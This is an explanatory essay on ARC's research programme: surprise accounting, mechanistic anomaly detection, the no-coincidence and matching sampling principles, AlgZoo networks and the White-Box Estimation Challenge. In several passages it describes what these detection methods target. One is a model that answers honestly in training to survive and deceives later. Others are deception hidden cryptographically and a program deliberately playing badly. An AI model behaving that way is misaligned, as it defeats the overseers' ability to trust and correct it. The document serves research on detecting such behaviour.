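The first term counts how often things in the explanation "work out" for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. An outcome with probability p counts as log₂(1/p) bits, so an outcome with a one-in-two chance counts as one bit.

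ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates. A final OR gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it returns TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible input combinations.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could as easily have been FALSE, so the total is 256 bits. The first clue, that the last gate is an OR, takes one bit to state because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs returns TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each output now takes log₂(1/0.75) bits, or about 0.415.

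The next clue is in the NOT gates. Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one input in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so noticing the pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, but this tendency weakens with each layer because the explanation doesn't yet account for how the AND and OR gates match up. At the final gate the correlation is −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78.125%.

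Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Specifying this takes seven more bits, one for each pair of gates. It now follows from De Morgan's law, a rule of logic, that the bottom half is the negation of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always returns TRUE and no surprise is left.

| Explanation so far | Bits in the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
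|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Plus pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Plus pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC had generated the top half of the circuit at random, copied and negated it, and joined the two halves with an OR gate, so it knew that 23 bits was probably the best possible score. For a trained network, ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

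Surprise accounting fixes a weakness in the replacement test. A second neural network trained to copy a neuron could pass that test, but surprise accounting would count the network's parameters against it. A table listing all 256 outputs of the circuit leaves nothing unexplained, but it takes 256 bits to write down, so it is no better than no explanation. ARC does accept a lookup table where no other explanation takes fewer bits in total, as may happen when a network has memorised facts.

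The example is much simpler than a real network. Noticing an OR gate adds one bit to the total because there were only two possibilities, but it is less clear how many bits to add for noticing something about a million weights that can each take almost any value. ARC describes surprise accounting as an informal framework with many missing details. In the third row of the table, noticing the pattern of NOT gates added 15 bits and removed barely more than that, although the pattern was essential to the full explanation. This may be a problem in practice, because ARC hoped to find explanations by gradually adjusting them to lower the total, and such a search could easily miss a pattern that substantially lowers the total only in combination with another.

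### Detecting the wrong reason

ARC hoped to use explanations to solve ELK through a method called mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers would first collect cases where the camera shows a face, or a diamond in a vault, and they are sure it is really there. They would explain why the model makes its predictions in those cases, then check whether the same explanation accounted for each new prediction.

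ARC considers a model M with a low average loss on a set of training inputs D. Researchers look for arguments Π that explain the low loss, meaning that the estimate G(average loss on D | Π) is low. They then take a new input x*, on which the model also has a low loss, and compute G(loss on x* | Π). If this estimate is low, Π also explains the low loss on x*. If it is high, the model has done well for some other reason, and the system raises an alarm.

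The diamond in the vault normally keeps looking the same because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but now the reason is that the robber made a good copy. ARC hoped the method would also catch a model that answers honestly in training to survive and plans to give false answers later, because different mechanisms would produce the answers.

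Whether the alarm is useful depends on how much Π contains. If Π described everything the model does, it would explain the low loss on x* whatever the mechanism, and the alarm would never go off. If it left out legitimate but rare mechanisms, harmless inputs would set the alarm off constantly. ARC intends to include only what is necessary to explain the training behaviour, but this requires a precise criterion for what is necessary.

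In late 2022 the problem took up about a third of ARC's research. By 2026 ARC had mostly set it aside, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal view of the work. Nobody had turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it, and the researcher could not say how it would work. Some colleagues remained optimistic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) had set the more concrete goal of predicting networks' outputs better than random sampling can. The 2026 plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small, with anomaly detection as an optional extra.

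### What changed after 2021

Like Christiano's earlier standard, ARC's calls for explaining a network's performance, so an account of a few interesting neurons is not enough. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (February 2025) treats a network's low loss as the surprising fact and aims to explain in full the mechanisms behind it.

The main difference is that ARC's explanations need not make sense to a person, whereas Christiano's handwritten substitutes had to. In December 2022 he argued that finding an explanation people can understand was probably much harder than finding any explanation at all. He imagined explaining why the words "happy" and "smile" go together in the output of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The explanation might itself have up to 175 billion parameters, far too many for anyone to read, but a computer might still find and use it. ARC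 also dropped the requirement because it does not think it safe to assume that people will be able to understand the dangerous parts of a model.

Christiano's argument relies on any comprehensible explanation also being an explanation, which is almost true by definition if ARC and human experts accept the same things as explanations. He acknowledged that they might not. An account that satisfies a human expert may fail as a formal heuristic argument, in which case ARC's goal could be the more ambitious one. ARC also wants to explain all of a network's performance, so it can't rely on the convenient assumptions about how networks store information that many interpretability methods make.

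Giving up comprehension also has a drawback, because a person who reads an explanation might notice a plan that nobody had thought to look for, as Olah hoped auditors would. ARC's estimator can estimate only what people specify. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, for instance, someone must supply a program that recognises one. Mechanistic anomaly detection was the part of ARC's plan that could have detected a danger nobody had described, so the lack of progress on it matters more than its optional status suggests.

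Neither Christiano nor ARC seems to have presented the later work as a continuation of the 2021 comments. ARC's 2024 overview of its most significant research begins with its report on ELK and does not mention the comments. Its discussion of curve detectors uses a diagram from Olah's team but leaves out Christiano's proposal to replace the detectors. The similarity may simply reflect one researcher's lasting view of what an explanation should achieve.

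### Can logic and statistics share a formalism?

A former ARC intern left unconvinced after about three months there. The intern later recalled in *steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025) that ARC seemed to want one formal language for both proofs and statistical guesses, though the two looked entirely separate. Mathematicians do make good guesses about primes by treating them as random, but simple statistical patterns turn up in many places. Chemists and information theorists both study DNA, and nobody concludes that a single theory must combine their fields.

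The intern was partly persuaded after talking with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and thinking more about the no-coincidence principle. The principle, proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, is that there is a reason for any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

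ARC's version concerns circuits that take 3n bits, return 3n bits and are reversible, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and if the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing such an output. The probability that none does is roughly e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, about 1,000 of the roughly one million inputs would be expected to produce such an output, but none does. Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

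ARC conjectures that whenever a circuit has the property, there is a reason, and that a computer can check this reason efficiently. More precisely, there should be a fast program that reads a circuit and a reasonably short piece of advice about it. For every circuit with the property, some advice would make the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice would. The program may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property, so it is less strict than a proof checker. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, ARC may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

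The principle gave the former intern a reason to combine logic and statistics, because listing all the reasons why circuits behave surprisingly requires both. A circuit might always return 0 for a logical reason, such as that part of it tests cases of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and the hypothesis is true. Another might return 1 unusually often for a statistical reason, such as that its last layer has more OR gates than AND gates.

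The intern defends the question more than ARC's answer, and still expects the most ambitious versions to fail. Some true statements have no proof, so some surprising behaviour may have no reason that anyone could state. Cryptography raises a more practical difficulty, because the reason for a circuit's behaviour can be practically impossible to find without a secret key. The intern therefore doubts that heuristic arguments will help much against a model that hides its deception in this way, and would like ARC to spend less time on universal claims and more on particular systems.

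ARC's response to the cryptographic problem is to watch a network during training and record each structure as it forms, before anything can disguise it. According to the 2026 account, the researchers do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano remains hopeful. In his talk *Explaining computational phenomena* on 31 August 2026, he presented a formal version of the conjecture that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He also argued from the history of mathematics that such explanations might be efficient to find.

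## Trying to explain very small networks completely

ARC has tried its definition on networks far smaller than the curve circuits. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters and still cannot fully explain it. ARC thinks researchers who want complete explanations have spent too little time on slightly complex models and too much on partly understanding enormous ones.

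The networks ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Each keeps a running record in d hidden neurons. On reading a number x, it updates the record h to

ReLU(Wh + ux),

where W and u are weights and ReLU turns negative values into zero. After the last number, further weights turn the record into a score for each position, and the highest score is the answer. For lists of n numbers, this takes d + d² + nd parameters. ARC tests the networks on numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero.

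| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy of trained network | Accuracy of ARC's handmade network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% |

### Forty bits for ten parameters

With only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller. In ARC's handmade network, one neuron ends up holding x₁ − x₀ and the other x₀ − x₁, with negative values replaced by 0. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number and 2 and 0 after the second. The first position then scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network correctly picks the 3.

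The trained network does nearly the same thing. Let D be the second position's score minus the first's. If x₀ and x₁ are the axes of a graph, rays from the origin divide it into six regions, and in each region

D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers specific to the region. The network is right if D is negative above the diagonal x₀ = x₁ and positive below it. Four regions lie wholly on one side of the diagonal, and there it is enough to check which coefficient is larger. When x₁ > x₀ > 0, for example, D is certain to be negative if a₁ is larger than a₀.

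The other two regions straddle the diagonal, one at each end. In these, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. If they were equal, D would change sign exactly on the diagonal. The slight mismatch tilts the line where it changes sign by about 1/4,096 of a radian, and the network gets the inputs between the two lines wrong. The two slivers together take up 1/2,048 of a radian. A full turn is 2π radians and the inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is

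1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate. ARC deduced it with only a handful of operations, whereas measuring the rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of test lists.

Under surprise accounting, the explanation takes about 40 bits. ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten parameters and whether each of the four entries of W is larger or smaller than 1. Comparing the coefficients in the four outer regions adds four bits, and finding two matches between coefficients, each to one part in 2¹¹, adds 11 bits per match. Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation is essentially exact. ARC considers the network fully understood because training plausibly needed about 40 bits of optimisation to make those coefficients match. That estimate is a judgement, since nobody measured how much optimisation the training did.

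The method is close to brute force. The number of regions grows exponentially in deeper networks, and checking them all would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

### A better network that explains too little

For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. It produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding.

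ARC looked for features among the 16 hidden neurons of the 432-parameter network. One neuron holds approximately the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent. Another holds how much the most recent number raised that maximum. Others combine these to compute what the maximum would be if a particular earlier number were missing. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is removed, and it then drops to the second-largest. For the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives 9, 7 and 9.

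ARC generalised this idea into a handmade network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 neurons and is 99% accurate. It is better at the task than the trained network, but it does not explain the trained network's accuracy. Using 99% as an estimate of that accuracy gives an error of 3.7 percentage points. Running the trained network on 33 random lists would typically give an equally good estimate.

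ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones. It had understood five neurons with few strong connections, but most of the other 11 are densely connected. Its descriptions of the five are approximate, and the errors are larger for more complex neurons. The trained network's mistakes may come from these errors, from the unexplained neurons or from both.

The replacement test that Christiano proposed in 2021 is demanding largely because the rest of the network has to keep working with the substitute. That constraint disappears when the substitute replaces the whole network. A few lines of ordinary code can find the second-largest number every time without explaining how the trained network does it. ARC therefore asks for an estimate of the trained network's own accuracy, deduced from its weights. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests adding noise to the weights and checking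 whether the method also predicts the altered networks' accuracy.

ARC has invited others to find a method that does this as efficiently as sampling. A commenter on Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) claimed to have calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The evidence is an AI-written summary of a private code repository. According to the summary, the network errs only when two numbers of adjacent rank are too close to separate, and the calculated accuracy of 0.953019 matches the sampled figure to every digit. That match is odd, because reducing the typical sampling error to one millionth would take about 45 billion samples. The code may only have sorted the errors in a particular sample by cause. The summary also doesn't compare error with computing cost, as ARC's challenge requires.

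### The matching sampling principle

If a network's outputs have variance V, the average of m randomly sampled outputs has an expected squared error of V/m. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic estimate is always at least as accurate with the same amount of compute, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a function takes n-bit inputs, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and it returns 1 on all 100 inputs someone tries. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because it includes the 100 observed outputs and keeps an average of 0 for the remaining inputs. Raising it to 1 would require a reason to expect that the function returns 1 on those inputs too.

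The principle seems plausible because an unexpected average ought to have a source. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits returns 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple argument would lead us to expect 50%. Several gates might share an input, which an explanation can include. Or it might be that only ten of the bits matter and the circuit happens to return 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to identify the ten bits, and the estimator can check the combinations itself.

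In the formal version, the estimator receives the network, an explanation no longer than roughly the size of the network, and a question c about it. In the time needed for about 1/ε² runs of the network, it must achieve

average of (estimate − truth)² ≤ ε² × average variance,

with both averages taken over random questions. Without the random questions, an explanation could simply state the answer. A stricter version, "train and explain", requires a second algorithm to find the explanation in roughly the time it took to train the network.

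ARC hopes for much larger gains on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Seeing it happen by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the estimates.

Christiano also described a bolder belief at ARC, that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) studied a conjecture of this kind, that a mechanistic estimator can always keep the sum of its squared errors finite when they are added up over ever larger budgets. Random sampling cannot, because its squared errors shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity. They found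 estimators that can do it for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. This does not refute the original principle, which requires mechanistic estimates only to match empirical methods.

### Random networks first

The principle's clearest success is on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights, without running the network. An MLP is a plain kind of network in which each layer feeds the next. The method, cumulant propagation, goes back to the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence.

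Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution, such as averages, variances, correlations between pairs and their equivalents for larger groups. The method starts from the known cumulants of the inputs, estimates those of the first layer's activations, and continues layer by layer. For instance, if a neuron's input follows a standard normal distribution, its average activation after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. In a wide network, each neuron sums many small terms, so its input is close to normal, and the method uses the higher cumulants to correct for the difference.

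For networks with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the best version is n times faster than sampling at the same accuracy. ARC also tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. However, they often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised them for real hardware.

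Rare events matter more for safety. N samples provide almost no information about an event with a probability far below 1/N. With about as much arithmetic as N samples require, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with an error of less than 30%. ARC also trained a small network to imitate another with mechanistic estimates of the loss. This did not outperform ordinary training, but in principle it could penalise a dangerous event that never appears in the training examples.

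All of this depends on the weights being random. Training can make particular high-order correlations important, and the current method would drop them. ARC hopes to add "advice" specifying which correlations to track, and to update it after each training step. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case and the advice as the much harder inductive step.

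Even the base case is incomplete. In 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to improve on ARC's methods, which break down as networks get deeper. The contest, run by the competition platform AIcrowd, allowed any technique, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. ARC reported that the leading entries in the warm-up round, which used networks with eight hidden layers, appeared to combine variants of its own method with trained networks.

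Phase 1 raised the number of layers to 32, and the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. Submissions for that round closed on 17 October. A participant's AI-assisted digest, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), describes a new mechanistic estimator that cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77%. On the same networks, its error was still nearly eight times that of sampling with carefully spaced inputs.

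The contest cannot refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good enough estimator exists, as judged against plain random sampling. So far, though, the contest does count against ARC's expectation that such estimators would be feasible to find for deep networks.

### Christiano's return to ARC

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026, planning to spend most of the next six months on its research agenda. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and considered ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

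In *Returning to ARC* he separates two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if gradient descent can produce a behaviour, a similar search can explain it. He gives this less than even odds. He estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

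He replied to readers that ARC wants an exhaustive, fine-grained understanding and cannot yet achieve it even for the simplest networks. Explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". ARC is also prepared to abandon any method that does not scale as well as training does.

This is a marked change from 2021, when Christiano was content to leave the effort of scaling up to later automation. He still starts with small networks, but now uses them to test methods that must work on large ones, so ARC regards its hand analysis of AlgZoo as a warm-up. The results so far give the change some support, because the work became much harder between 32 and 432 parameters. But they don't meet the condition he set in 2021 for putting scale first, which was that researchers had worked through many examples without learning anything general. Three networks are too few, and the leave-one-out maxima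 did carry over from one neuron to the next.

One reader asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. Christiano replied that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games would take. If the program sometimes played badly on purpose, the system would predict a lower chance of winning in those games, but it would never label the program as not "trying".

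### What needs explaining

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. He put the ambitious agenda's chance of success at about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network learns from data. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so nothing inside the network can explain why the words go together. ARC would have to accept such facts without explanation. But if it also accepted "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a fact about the data, it would miss the deception it was looking for. He saw no clear way to separate the facts ARC could accept from the ones it needed to explain.

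He also doubted that a search for explanations would focus on the right things. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use enormous resources rediscovering Newton's theory, and run out before it found anything relevant to deception.

After his return, Christiano replied that ARC's plans had become much more definite. If a network's task and inputs are fully specified, as in AlgZoo, ARC now aims to explain everything and accepts no brute facts. It also no longer chooses which behaviours to explain. A network with a trillion parameters should have a single explanation of about the same size, built up during training, that helps to answer typical questions about it. ARC leaves details without any structure to the estimator, which captures more of them as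 it gets more compute.

For real data, ARC would separately learn facts about the world, preferring simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack", and then explain the model's behaviour given those facts. This preference should rule out "This model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano acknowledged that ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn, and that the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious.

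His answer to the "Obama" problem is reasonable but untested, and ARC has put off the test until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. The reply does make failure easier to recognise, because the 432-parameter network's task and inputs are completely defined, so nobody can blame a failure to explain it on obscure facts about the world. Matolcsi himself had said he would be extremely impressed by a method that explained several networks doing different algorithmic tasks.

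### Why ARC wants to watch training

A good explanation of a network may exist but be practically impossible to find from the finished weights. ARC's 2026 account of its research points out that most cryptographers believe a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It would scramble a program so that nobody could tell, in any reasonable time, whether the scrambled version came from that program or from another of the same size that always gives the same outputs. A neural network is also a program, so someone who sees only its finished weights might, in theory, be unable to work out how it reaches its answers.

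This is why ARC wants to record structure as it forms during training. The "train and explain" version of the principle therefore gives the explaining algorithm the same random numbers that the training used, so it can reconstruct the whole process. Suppose a training procedure tries millions of random networks and keeps the one with the strangest average output. The finished weights may contain no short explanation for the strange average, but someone who observed the training would know that the procedure had selected for it.

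The cryptographic argument concerns the worst case and gives no reason to think that ordinary training scrambles networks this way. But the 432-parameter network is hard to explain even though nobody tried to disguise it. Watching training would also take a lot of work. If finding the explanation takes as long as training the model, the total work doubles, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe. The watching also has to begin when training does, but a company may keep building on a base model it trained years earlier. Matolcsi thought ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.
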